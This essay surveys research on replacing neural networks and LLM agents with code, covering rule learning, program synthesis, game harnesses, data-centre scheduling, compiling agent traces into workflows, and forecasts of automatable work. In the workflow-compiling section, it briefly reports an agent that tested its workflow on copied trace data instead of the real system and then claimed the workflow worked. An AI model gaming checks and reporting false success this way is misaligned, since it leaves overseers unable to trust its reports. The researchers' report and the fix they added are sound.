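CLIPPER was compared only with other readable models, so its results don't show how its rules compare with less readable ones. The difference in accuracy may have been small, though. CLIPPER's eight tables come from a collection that Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) used to compare readable and less readable models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They tested seven readable models, each of which adds up one curve per column, against seven common machine-learning methods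 on 20 tables, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The results in *XNNTab* (2025) are a little less favourable to readable models. Its neural network, which was designed to be readable, beat the conventional readable models on nearly all of the paper's tables but scored slightly below XGBoost, a large ensemble of decision trees, on four of them.

A small gap fits the argument about label noise, since nobody can tell from a table whether a particular customer will leave. Choosing among the readable methods still takes trial and error. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 of them on 216 tables in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Measurable properties of the table predicted fairly reliably which method would do best when the answer was a number, but not when it was yes or no.

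### Rules for text

CLIPPER's advantage was larger on text. Kumar and colleagues used five datasets, two for detecting spam and three for telling positive from negative sentences in reviews. SLIPPER's rules can only test whether a word is present. With the same restriction and 750 examples, the LLM's rules had an average error of 16.4%, against 26.0% for SLIPPER. When the LLM could read the raw text and write regular expressions, the average error fell to 14.8%.

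Part of that lead comes from a single dataset, YouTube comments. SLIPPER's error there rose from 23% with 100 examples to 34% with 750, which suggests something went wrong. Without YouTube, the gap between SLIPPER and the raw-text rules shrinks from 11.2 points to 7.7.

The LLM's training data may also have included these old public datasets. Kumar and colleagues checked this with economics abstracts whose labels appeared only after the LLM's training data ended. With 750 examples, the LLM's raw-text rules still had the lowest error, 6.9% against SLIPPER's 8.4%, but its word-only rules did slightly worse than SLIPPER, at 9.0%. The lead was therefore smaller on unfamiliar data, and it depended on letting the LLM write rules that match phrases as well as words.

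Even the best rules got 19% to 25% of the review sentences wrong. In 2018, Google's neural network BERT got about 5% wrong on a similar set of sentences from film reviews. The comparison favours BERT, which had some 67,000 labelled sentences to learn from. Still, people can praise or complain in far more ways than a dozen rules can list, so making rules easier to write probably won't close the gap.

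In another of the team's tests, the error depended heavily on how the LLM's work was organised. The task was to sort customers' questions to a bank into five topics. RuleChef, a rival system, has an LLM write a small set of rules and then revise them. With the same LLM and the same 200 examples, RuleChef had an error of 39.7% and CLIPPER 8.0%. RuleChef usually ended up with one broad pattern per topic, which left about half the questions without a label.

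Kumar and colleagues also had the LLM write functions that extract ten kinds of value from patient notes, including age, weight and blood sodium. These functions reached an F1 score of 93.7 out of 100. Patterns that the team developed with a much stronger LLM, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 95.3. When the small LLM could write only regular expressions, its expressions scored 90.8. Python functions can also do calculations, such as converting a platelet count of "233 k" to 233,000.

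Nine of the ten values are numbers, and the tenth is the patient's sex. This fits the result for Italian liver-cancer reports, where patterns nearly matched an LLM on numbers but not on clinical concepts. The rules did much worse at deciding which of 55 medical calculators to use for a note. With about 3,300 training notes, the LLM's rules were right 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER's 30.9%. Some of the errors came from the task setup, because neither program received the doctor's question and a single note could suit several calculators.

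### Images

In 2024 two researchers who hoped to make AI safer by building it from plain code tested the idea on photographs of flowers. They had an LLM, Claude, chart how visual features combine into objects, such as petals around a central disk making a flower head. They then trained a tiny network to detect each feature and combined the networks according to the chart. The resulting system could tell one kind of flower from other pictures 76% or 79% of the time, depending on the version of the write-up. Guessing would score 50%, and a single small network trained directly on the task scored 92%.

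Every detector in this prototype was a neural network, so the experiment does not test how well code can recognise petals. It does suggest that restricting perception to named parts lowers accuracy. The chart of petals and disks left out some of the information that the single network used to reach 92%.

In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) came closer to writing image recognition as code. An LLM writes up to 1,000 Python functions, each of which computes one number from an image. A random forest, here a set of 500 decision trees, then uses these numbers to vote on the answer.

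The better method directs the LLM to specific mistakes. It grows a decision tree, finds the branch with the most errors, gives the LLM the names of the classes mixed up there, and prompts it to write new functions that separate them. For a branch that contained mostly handwritten 5s and 8s, the LLM wrote a function that counts the ink pixels with only one inked neighbour. Such pixels occur at the ends of a stroke, and a 5 has loose ends while an 8 is closed.

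| Task | Forest with LLM-written functions | Forest on raw pixels | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.9% | 95.6% | 98.8% |
| Small pictures of clothing | 88.5% | 88.3% | 90.9% |

A thousand written functions added only 1.3 points on digits and 0.2 on clothing over a forest that received just the raw pixels (middle column), so they account for little of the code's closeness to the neural networks. The pictures are tiny, grey and centred, which makes them easy for almost any method, and Poesia and Sampaio themselves treat these datasets as a sanity check.

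The LLM also saw only the names of the classes, not the images, though current models could look directly at the misclassified images. A deeper limitation is that each function starts from the raw pixels and can't use the others' outputs, whereas a deep network computes features from other features. The evidence that code needing little compute can replace learned vision will remain very weak until someone removes both limitations and tries ordinary photographs.

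Readable functions helped show what a classifier had learned. Poesia and Sampaio trained one to tell land birds from water birds. It correctly classified every land bird photographed on land, but only 84% of those on a water background. Two of the functions that contributed most to one of the errors measured vegetation. In another test, their system detected AI-written text with an F1 score of 98.8, against 99.0 for the best neural detector. One of its most important functions measured the share of quotation marks that were curly. Human writers nearly always used one style throughout, while the AI-written texts often mixed both. This difference is an accident of the dataset, and anyone could defeat the rule with a single search-and-replace.

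People can read each of these functions in a minute, but a whole model can be very long. One of the chess models that Poesia and Sampaio built the same way had as many as 50,000 lines of Python, not counting its 500 trees of up to 50 levels each. Although such a component is code, reviewing it would take months, so it offers only some of the benefit that people want from code.

### Prior knowledge in place of data

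Those chess models predict White's chance of winning from the position on the board, with Stockfish's estimates as the correct answers. The written functions made a large difference here. Poesia and Sampaio checked how often the move each model rated best matched Stockfish's first choice. Random moves matched 11.4% of the time, a forest given only the piece on each square matched 14.5%, and the best forest with LLM-written functions matched 33.5%.

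Chess players have names for what matters in a position, and an LLM used this vocabulary to write functions for features such as the total value of each side's pieces and how close unobstructed pawns were to promotion. Nobody has a comparable vocabulary for the pixels of a shirt. The written functions helped far more with chess than with recognising shirts, even though evaluating a chess position is surely harder. This may be the best evidence in these experiments that perceptual ambiguity, rather than difficulty, limits code.

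The same experiment shows the effect of the amount of training data. The forest, trained on 200,000 positions, matched Stockfish's move slightly more often than a neural network trained on 50 million, which matched it 30.3% of the time. An earlier team had trained the same kind of network on 500 million positions, and it matched 58.5% of the time. The forest could not have improved as much with more data, because it gained almost nothing from examples beyond the first 200,000.

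The old advice to write rules when examples are scarce and train a network when they are plentiful still seems right, though for a slightly different reason. An expert's knowledge used to make up for the missing examples. Now an LLM's general knowledge does, and it costs much less.

Kumar and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the names of columns and categories in their tables with meaningless codes, leaving the data unchanged. With 250 examples, the error of the LLM's rules rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Statistical search, which ignores names, had an error of 23.1% on the same tables. The LLM's whole advantage on small tables therefore seems to have come from knowing what words like "income" and "age" mean. An LLM would probably be less useful for writing rules about factory sensor readings with labels like "X17", at least until somebody explained the labels to it.

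### Turning a trained network into code

Another way to get code is to train a network first and then work out what program it has learned. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for very small networks. Their system, MIPS, uses no LLM. The networks read a list one item at a time and store a few numbers as a memory of what came before. MIPS turns such a network into Python in several steps:

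1. It trains networks of different sizes and keeps the smallest that gets every test right.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network does.
3. It records the contents of the memory on many inputs and looks for clusters. For the addition of binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, enough to store two yes-or-no facts.
4. It tabulates how each cluster and each new input lead to the next cluster, then searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

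In the addition example, the two facts were the current digit of the sum and the carry. The program takes the carry and the next digit of each number, outputs 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 when at least two are. This is the standard way to add in binary, which the network had learned from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues then used a proof tool to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those not covered in training or testing.

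The simplification in step 2 makes the programs easier to read. Without it, the program for adding up the last five numbers in a list was a confusing mix of constants such as 198 and 483. The simplified program stores the last few numbers and adds them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading LLM in January 2024, solved 30 of the 62 when given a short example and three tries to guess the rule. Together, the two solved 43. MIPS failed on some tasks because the clusters were blurred, which put a few wrong entries in the table, and the search for a formula then failed. On others, such as finding the most frequent digit so far, the network stored a continuously varying quantity, so there were no separate clusters.

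A programmer could write code for nearly all of the 62 tasks in a few lines, including those that MIPS could not solve. Its failures therefore reflect the difficulty of reading networks and are not evidence against using code for those tasks. Its successes are limited too, because Michaud and colleagues left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, and the largest network they needed had a memory of 81 numbers. The network that added numbers had learned a short program, but a network that recognises flowers may not contain one to extract.

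### Programs that play games

LLMs often lose games by breaking the rules. In one chess contest, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write a program to prevent this. The program contains a function that checks whether a move is legal. If the LLM picks an illegal move, the program rejects it and prompts the LLM for another.

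The team didn't tell the LLM which moves were legal at each turn, and deleted lists of available moves from some of the games. A test harness ran each version of the code in ten parallel games until it made an illegal move, then passed up to five of the errors back to the LLM for a revision. The system kept many versions and usually revised one that had done well, but sometimes revised others. It needed 14.5 revisions on average and 64 for chess.

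The final programs made no illegal moves in any of 145 games, in tests of up to 10,000 moves per game. If the moves were independent, the true rate of illegal moves would be below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence that the programs follow the rules, but not proof, because moves within a game are related and a test can easily miss a rare situation, such as an unusual type of pawn capture in chess.

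Lou and colleagues then removed the LLM from play and had it write programs that chose the moves. On 16 one-player games, these programs had an average score of 0.870 out of 1. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, a leading model at the end of 2025, averaged 0.844. The code scored higher than GPT-5.2 on three games, the same on eight and lower on five, so its margins must have been larger in the games where it did better. GPT-5.2 played each game only five times because of the cost. Its games and those of a version without extended reasoning cost about $640 in total, while the code ran for almost nothing.

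The team did not try this for two-player games, which they considered much harder. A good player has to anticipate the opponent, which usually requires searching through possible continuations during the game.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had an LLM write a Python simulator of each two-player game from the rules in English and records of five games played at random. A standard search program then used the simulator to try out 1,000 continuations before each move, so the LLM did not need to know how to play well. Each recorded move also tested the simulator, which had to predict the position that followed.

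This system beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, the LLM that had written the simulators, in nine of ten games. Four of the ten were new games the team had invented, so the LLM couldn't have memorised code for them. For a simple form of poker, writing a simulator that passed all its tests took fewer than five LLM calls on average.

Gin rummy was the exception, as its simulator still passed only about 78% of its tests after 500 calls. The system did well against Gemini anyway, but mainly because Gemini played so badly. Lehrach and colleagues blame the simulator's failures on the game's scoring, which has several stages and many special cases, and think five games were too few to convey it. Yet people can clearly code gin rummy by hand, since the researchers graded the LLM's version against a correct program written by people.

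### A scheduling rule for data centres

Google uses LLM-written code every day to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. Each job needs processor capacity and memory, and if a machine runs out of one, whatever it has left of the other is wasted. The code came from AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has an LLM propose changes to them, and scores each version automatically, in this case with a simulator of the data centres.

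The rule it found fits on one line. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The score of the machine is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two are smallest when *c* equals *m*, so they favour machines where the job would use up both resources evenly.

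Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, which gives *c* = 0.5, *m* = 0.1 and a score of −5.8. Another has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.25 and the score is −2.5. The rule picks the second machine. Two such jobs on the first machine would use all its processors and leave 32 gigabytes of memory that no other job could use.

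Google reported that the job-scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. Its engineers preferred the code to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to understand, debug and deploy. Job scheduling suits this approach unusually well, since the input is a handful of numbers and any rule can be tested in the simulator. But many companies have similar problems, and some probably use a trained model where one line of code would be enough.

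### Where cheap code stops

In every clear success, a computer could score a draft of the code with almost no computation, by running a rule on a training table, replaying a game or simulating a data centre. The inputs were also already structured as columns, board positions or quantities. These two conditions usually occur together, but some of the cases meet only one of them.

Functions for pictures of digits and clothing are easy to score automatically, because there are tens of thousands of labelled pictures to test them on, but the LLM-written functions gained almost nothing over raw pixels. Rules for review sentences are also easy to score, and they still performed far worse than networks can. Automatic scoring is therefore not enough when the input is ambiguous, however many drafts the LLM writes. Gin rummy has structured input and is easy to score, but the code failed for a different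 reason. A long specification needs tests that cover all of it, and five random games can't contain every special case.

Research on games has barely tested ambiguous input. Lou and colleagues excluded nine games played in free-form language, such as Mafia, in which players try to deflect suspicion through conversation. Lehrach and colleagues left games with free text or pictures to future work. The perfect record on 145 games covers only games whose moves have a fixed format.

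Recent systems for visual reasoning are designed on the assumption that a learned component will handle perception. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026), which concerns puzzles about the concept that a set of pictures shares, instructs the LLM to write a program in two phases. The program first locates the relevant objects, using functions that return their positions, and then classifies the picture with ordinary operations. *Once Upon an Input* (2025) likewise extracts symbols from the input before writing a program for them. It reports that, on two sets of image problems, 12.7% of the well-formed programs from an earlier method without this division tried to analyse the picture with standard image-processing libraries, an approach the paper calls "fundamentally brittle".

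Most of these experiments used small or fairly old LLMs, and nobody has repeated the image tests with the strongest models of late 2026. The measured gaps are therefore upper limits on how much performance code would lose today. The gaps most likely to shrink are in tasks like gin rummy, where a program is known to exist but the LLM failed to write it. For photographs and loosely worded text, no such program is known, so a stronger LLM may not close the gap.

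## Workflows compiled from the behaviour of AI agents

An AI agent is an LLM that runs in a loop. The LLM picks an action (such as opening a calendar), ordinary code carries it out, and the LLM reads the result and picks the next action. Agents are flexible, but they work out the whole procedure again each time a job recurs, and not always in the same way. Several groups have therefore built compilers that read traces, the records of an agent's past runs, and turn as much of the procedure as possible into code.

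Most of the experiments so far tested single subtasks that researchers had picked. A trace of an agent's work covers every step of a job, and the compiler has to turn each step into code or leave it to a model. Model calls are slow and cost money, so compiler builders want to leave as few as possible. The steps still left to a model are fairly direct evidence of where code is not enough, at least for that job and compiler.

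### Sorting steps by what they can output

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps by the range of values they can produce. Code handles EXECUTE steps, which call an app or compute something from values already at hand. DECIDE steps pick one option from a list that the workflow can supply, and a cheap model that only makes such choices handles them. GENERATE steps need an LLM because they produce values that nobody can list in advance, such as the text of an email.

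Code also checks the three kinds of step differently. For an EXECUTE step, the code can inspect the app that the step changed. For a DECIDE step, it can reject an answer that isn't on the list. For a GENERATE step, it can check only the format of the answer, so generated text never determines which step comes next.

The team tested this in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps and about a hundred fictional users. An agent running the LLM DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did 46 jobs of three types. A second agent with the same LLM read the traces, without a description of the jobs, and wrote one workflow for each type. It ran each workflow on the traced cases and repaired the code until it left the apps in the same state as the original runs had. In an early experiment, the second agent copied the artists from the traces into its own program, ran the workflow on the copy and reported that it worked.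 The team then added a rule that every value must come from the real system.

In the *alarm* task, a user asks to move the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and switch off the others. Code logs in and lists the alarms. A model classifies the request as being about the wake-up or the go-to-sleep alarm, and then as a move earlier or later. Code reads the "40 minutes", moves the alarm from 7:00 to 6:20, disables the others and reports completion.

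In the *artist* task, the user wants to follow all classical artists on Spotify who have at least 22 followers. Code fetches the genres that exist in the app, a model picks the one the request refers to, and code finds the matching artists and follows them.

The *song* task is to remove all songs released before 2021, and code does this without a model. The code finds the year and one of four comparisons ("before", "after", "in or before", "in or after") in the task sentence. It then goes through the library and the playlists, removes the matching songs and checks that they are gone.

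| Task | Steps in the workflow | Model calls per run | What the model picks | Runs needed to repay the compiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 13 | 0 | Nothing | 31 |
| Alarms | 16 | 2 | The type of alarm, earlier or later | 41 |
| Artists | 20 | 1 | The genre | 50 |

On 30 new cases, ten per task, the workflows got all 30 right and the original agent got 29. The agent's one failure was minor, since it changed the right alarms but returned a time where the test expected no answer. The median workflow run cost $0.000023, 98 times less than the agent's, and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. When the team gave the DECIDE questions to a large LLM instead of the cheap model, the average cost rose sevenfold and the results stayed the same. Even then a run cost 20 times less than the agent's, so most of the saving came from removing the agent's loop.

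García-Carrasco and colleagues argue that the number of model calls in a workflow depends on how the instruction names things. It doesn't follow the workflow's length. For example, code can extract a year directly from the instruction, but genres exist only in the app's data, so a model has to match the user's word to an entry there.

This is plausible for real users, but the test can't support it. The three tasks had only 20 different instructions, and every instruction in the test had already appeared in a trace. Only the users, alarms, songs and dates were new. A table with 20 rows could have replaced all the model calls. Even without a table, code could have found the genre by searching the sentence for each one on the list. A model becomes useful when somebody asks for "the alarm that gets me up", and the test had no requests like that. The samples are also small, and ten successes out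 of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 74%.

### Invoices and medical notes

Trooskens and colleagues compile workflows from written specifications instead of traces, but they also have to decide whether each step needs a learned component or can be written as code. Their insurance workflow uses an LLM only to read the chart. The lead authors work at XY.AI Labs, which sells such systems, so they have an interest in the result.

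One of their tests uses 400 cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which the system has to pick the right function for a request in English and fill in the arguments. Compiled code completed 96% of the cases without calling a model at run time, and the other 16 failed during compilation. The paper reports 400 compilations, one per case, so the LLM apparently read each request and wrote a separate program for it. If so, the result shows that an LLM can turn a clear request into working code, but it is little evidence that code can interpret requests without a model.

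The other test is much harder for code. It uses DocILE, a set of 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned, from hundreds of vendors. The key fields include the invoice number, date and total. The line items are the rows listing what the customer bought. The LLM was Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model.

| Method | Key fields | Line items | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
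| Code that calls an LLM to read each field | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
| One LLM call for the whole invoice | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

The paper's text reports an 80-point gap on key fields, but the figures in its table differ by about 60 points. The gap on line items is only 21 points, probably because line items are table rows that share one layout.

Regular expressions did worst on customer names (10.1%) and currency amounts (9.2%). Names are hard to match with a pattern because a company can be called almost anything. The poor result on amounts is surprising, since CLIPPER's rules did well on numbers in patient notes, with an F1 score of 93.7 out of 100.

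Amounts on an invoice are easy to find, but it is hard to tell which one is the total when the page also lists unit prices, subtotals and tax. Vendors label the total with different words and put the label above the number, beside it or at the other end of the line, and a bad scan can garble both the label and the number. In a patient note, a measurement's name is usually right next to its value, as in "sodium 140".

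The medical test was also easier in other ways. Kumar and colleagues told the program which value to look for in each note, and tested only the ten most common values. Their LLM saw up to 55 labelled notes at a time and had ten rounds to write rules for each value. The rules could also return nothing when no pattern matched. The rules missed about 9% of the values, and about 4% of the answers they returned were wrong.

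It therefore seems to matter less whether a value is a number than whether the text around it identifies it in a few predictable ways. By that reasoning, an office with only three suppliers might manage with a separate set of patterns for each, because a supplier's total tends to stay in the same place on the invoice. The code would have far fewer layouts to cover, although the invoices would be no easier to read in general.

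### Choices that the traces leave open

An agent may open the contacts app before the payment app because the payment requires a phone number, or the order may be arbitrary. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) distinguishes these cases by recording a dependency between two actions only if the later one uses a value that must have come from the earlier one. The compiler then traces each input to its source. An input can be a constant, something the user said, a copy of an earlier output or a value calculated from one. A model has to supply any other input when the workflow runs.

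They tried this on three traces in which an agent requested money through Venmo, a payment app. The traces contained 34 calls to apps, about half of which only looked up documentation, and the compiled workflow needs 11. The one choice left to a model is whether to look for the other person among the user's Venmo friends or in the phone's contacts. The traces showed the agent doing both, but never why it picked one or the other.

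El Yadouni and Li first claimed that the workflow needed both routes, but withdrew the claim after running the alternatives and finding that the phone contacts alone would have worked in all three cases. As they point out, a trace records which path an agent took, not which other paths would have worked. So a compiler may leave a step to a model even when one line of code would do, because three traces are too few to determine whether the step needs a model.

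To check how the workflow handled cases it had not been compiled from, it was tested on each of the three cases using only the routes seen in the other two traces. It passed 15 of 21 checks, including all of those for two cases. In the remaining case, the person was listed only in the phone's contacts, which neither of the other traces had used, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money. Hand-written rules replaced the model's choice in this test, so the score measures those rules as well as the compiled code.

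For another job, which takes songs from a to-do list and changes a Spotify playlist, TraceCompiler produced no workflow. The logs had merged adding a song and removing a song into a single action, and nothing else in the three traces showed which one the user wanted. Better logs probably would have. AppWorld has 56 recurring jobs of this kind, and El Yadouni and Li compiled only these two, so it isn't known how often TraceCompiler would produce no workflow.

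### Models at the entrance and the exit

*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig et al., 2026) divides a program by the flow of information. Input steps turn what the user wrote into exact values, computation steps work out the result, and output steps put it into words. In its example, an analyst tells an agent each week to update the "LA" rentals in a workbook and flag scams. The program looks up "LA" in a stored table that maps it to Los Angeles. If the abbreviation isn't there, a model picks from the existing sheets. To flag scams, the program can ask a model a yes-or-no question about each listing or use a regular expression to look for demands to send money before the first visit.

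The team tested the method on 120 office requests generated from 12 templates. One request was to plot the number of engaged users if it had fallen by more than 10% since a given date. A coding agent wrote one program per template, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small LLM, handled any model calls the programs made. All 120 requests succeeded in all three runs. An agent using the same LLM and written instructions from an earlier run succeeded in all three runs on 96% of the requests, and used about 70 times as many input tokens (the word fragments in which LLM text is counted).

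When one prompt combined up to ten requests, the agent's accuracy fell to 23%, partly because it mixed up the instructions and drew plots nobody had asked for. The programs still made no mistakes. *LLM-as-Code* offers a general explanation. A model that picks every next step risks an error each time, and the risk grows over a long job, whereas a written loop always runs the right number of times.

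The programs contained 69 places where code could call a model, 49 for interpreting part of the request and 20 for wording the reply. None of them was in the computation, because the coding agent had turned every decision there into a rule. A stored value was enough for 37 of the 49 places that dealt with interpreting the request.

That boundary looks so clean partly because the benchmark only includes requests whose answers a program can grade. This leaves out judgements such as whether a rental listing is suspicious. Sabouri and colleagues say that benchmarks rarely include vague terms like "suspicious", and they plan to build one that does.

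*Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division with a different design. An LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a program for a task and puts the values that may change at the top. It also invents variants of the task, and the system rejects a program whose answers don't change as they should. When a similar task arrives, a short LLM call fills in the new values and the same code runs.

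This worked best on GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 school maths problems in 50 versions each, with different names and numbers. The system solved 92.6% of the 5,000 versions without writing a new program. Overall, it was 98.3% accurate and cost a seventh as much as an ordinary agent with the same LLM, which was 97.3% accurate. On slightly altered versions of GAIA, a set of research questions that often require web searches and files, the system solved only 20.1% without a new program and was about as accurate as the agent overall.

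Only 7.1% of the 3,541 GAIA programs passed any step to a model, and none of the 4,999 programs for the maths problems did. These counts can make a job look more suited to code than it is, because they leave out the reading that a model does before the program starts. Even a maths problem that needed no new program took two short LLM calls, one to find the numbers in the text and one to check the result. The model reads the problem and the code does the calculation, much as in the experiments with handwritten digits.

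The method did worse than the ordinary agent on one-off office tasks in a web browser, solving 62.4% of them compared with 84.9%, and it cost 2.4 times as much. Most failures ended on the wrong web page. Some orders, for instance, never reached the confirmation page. An agent can notice this because it looks at the screen after each action, but the programs probably didn't check. In longer tasks that update many records, a mistake in the program tends to repeat on every record. One program, written without the check on variants, ignored its input and saved the same values each time.

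### How a step changes category

García-Carrasco and colleagues treat a step's category as a property of the current version of the workflow, and their results support this. They compiled each task three times from the same traces. All nine workflows solved their ten test cases, but they divided the work between code and models differently. The main song workflow recognises "before" or "after" in code, while both recompiled versions leave this to a model. In versions built from three or ten traces, an LLM reads the year in an open-ended GENERATE step, although a short regular expression does this in the main workflow.

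With more traces, a compiler can sometimes write a step as code. A single trace doesn't show which details vary, so the compiler's code treated every request like the one in the trace. Its alarm workflow solved four of the ten test cases and its song workflow solved two. With three traces, both workflows solved every case. FlashScript's programs also failed on some new requests when the coding agent had seen only one run. The template, which shows what can change, fixed these failures.

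A rule learned from a successful run can be wrong. In one run that Sabouri and colleagues used, the agent compared the sums of two quantities when it should have compared their percentage growth. Both methods happened to give the same answer, so the grader accepted it. The written instructions based on that run kept the mistake, and an agent using them scored 0.67 on that template, compared with 0.87 for an agent without instructions. The coding agent noticed and corrected the mistake when it planned the program.

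A *better interface* can also remove the need for a model. García-Carrasco and colleagues give the example of an app that accepts a genre as a search filter instead of returning every artist. If the user also picked the genre from a menu, the program would have no sentence to interpret, because the user would do the interpreting, as doctors did for MYCIN.

Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes a system at Microsoft Azure Networking that moves procedures into code as evidence builds up. It handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of incident and needs a person's approval before it changes anything. A procedure can then advance in two stages:

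1. It becomes a hybrid, with fixed steps and an LLM only for interpreting, classifying or summarising, after at least ten successful runs. At least 90% of the runs must have used the same sequence of actions, none may have broken a safety rule, and no person may have recently overruled the agent.
2. It becomes pure code after at least 50 successful hybrid runs in which the LLM's classifications were at least 99% consistent. A rule must cover all the input seen so far, the tests must pass without the LLM, and a person must review the code.

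After eight months, pure code handled about 45% of incidents, hybrids 30% and agents 25%. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%, while the number of incidents had roughly doubled. These figures come from one company, without a control group. The percentages are shares of all incidents, so a few common kinds of incident could account for most of the 45%.

Malik argues that each move towards code preserves or improves safety, because code is easier to reproduce and check. Code does seem better in those respects, but it can also repeat the same mistake on every run. The 99% figure measures how consistent the LLM's outputs are, and they can be consistently wrong. Fifty successes in a row are also compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, so the human review and later monitoring are important.

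Procedures can also move back. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and broke the code that read it. The system returned the procedure to the hybrid stage so that an LLM could read the new format, then restored the pure code after a series of clean runs. The meaning of the output hadn't changed, and an engineer who classified the step as suitable for code the day before the update would have been right.

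A useful prediction therefore has to include its conditions. The claim "reading the total from an invoice needs a model" is too vague to test until it specifies, for example, scanned invoices from any vendor and a hundred labelled examples. That version might be true even if the same claim about a single vendor is false. Making the prediction also requires knowing how much the input varies, which often becomes clear only after some runs. Malik's system avoids this problem by starting with an agent and waiting for the evidence. That is sensible when a person can approve the early actions, but it doesn't help a designer who must choose before the first run.

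## Attempts to predict the division in advance

Designers who divide a system before its first run have to predict which subtasks need a learned component and which can be written as code. Economists have made similar predictions for over twenty years about which work computers will take over. Since 2024, researchers have also tested whether an LLM can identify when it should write code.

### Rules that people can state

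Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their examples include bookkeeping and monitoring the temperature of a steel line. To explain why other tasks can't be programmed this way, they cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He also observed that nobody learns to drive by studying the theory of the motor car. Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as examples of tasks for which nobody could write the rules.

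Both examples have held up as forecasts about code, but the 2003 paper's category was too pessimistic about machines, which now do both tasks using learned components for the perception. Neural networks designed by Yann LeCun and his colleagues were already reading several million cheques a day by 1998. The paper mentions neural networks only in a footnote, as a technology under development that had played little part in the computer revolution.

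Polanyi's problem is that people apply rules they can't state. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, described how machine learning gets around this by inferring the rules from examples of people at work.

Autor and colleagues tested their category of routine work on American employment data from 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s onwards, mostly in the industries adopting computers fastest, and the shift was negligible in the 1960s. This is good evidence that the category reflects a real difference between kinds of work across millions of jobs, but it doesn't show how often the label is right for a single task.

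Labelling a new task is also hard because one has to know whether rules would work before trying them. Experts can be wrong about this, since they may be able to state many rules without those rules being good enough. Chess players stated plenty of rules for Stockfish's old evaluation, but a small network still did better.

A correct label can also become wrong later if someone changes the task so that code can do it, and a forecaster who considers only the original task will miss this. Two of the paper's footnotes give examples. One cites the economist Herbert Simon, who observed in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility, so a robot without much vision can fit a windscreen if every car stops in the same place. The other notes that cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work without learning to verify a signature.

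### A questionnaire for 964 occupations

In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published a list of questions for judging whether machine learning suits a task. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, extended the list to 23 statements, each rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They applied it to 2,069 work activities from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Ten members of the public scored each activity through a crowdsourcing site, according to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. The researchers then averaged the activity scores to get a score for each of 964 occupations.

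Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.90, followed by undertakers at 3.89. Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78. Most occupations scored close to the mean of 3.47, because nearly every job mixes suitable and unsuitable activities. Scores for single activities ranged more widely, from 2.38 to 4.48, which supports assessing subtasks instead of whole jobs.

According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the 23 items have equal weight and cover matters such as whether a computer can read the outputs, how complex and abstract the task is, how much data exists, how routine and rule-based the work is, and how much is at stake. Several of these are candidate predictors discussed earlier. But rule-based work seems to score as *more* suitable for machine learning, although it is also the easiest to write as code. A high score therefore means roughly that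 a computer could do the task, and doesn't show which kind of component it would need. For example, credit authorizers, who decide whether a customer's charge can go through, have one of the five highest scores (3.78), although much of that decision is a matter of comparing an amount with a limit.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that the questionnaire covers only near-term technical feasibility and would need updating as the technology changed. Nobody seems to have compared the 2018 scores with what companies later automated. The published comparisons are between one index and another. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which rated how far LLMs could speed up each occupation's tasks, found that its ratings generally correlated positively with earlier measures of exposure to software and AI. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) found a negative relationship between its scores and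 the 2018 ones in two regressions and a positive relationship in three. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review that found that different methods often reach contradictory conclusions.

Researchers have begun to produce the data needed to check the scores properly by matching real conversations with Microsoft's and Anthropic's chatbots to O*NET activities. These data show where people use an LLM, but not whether a short program would have done the same job.

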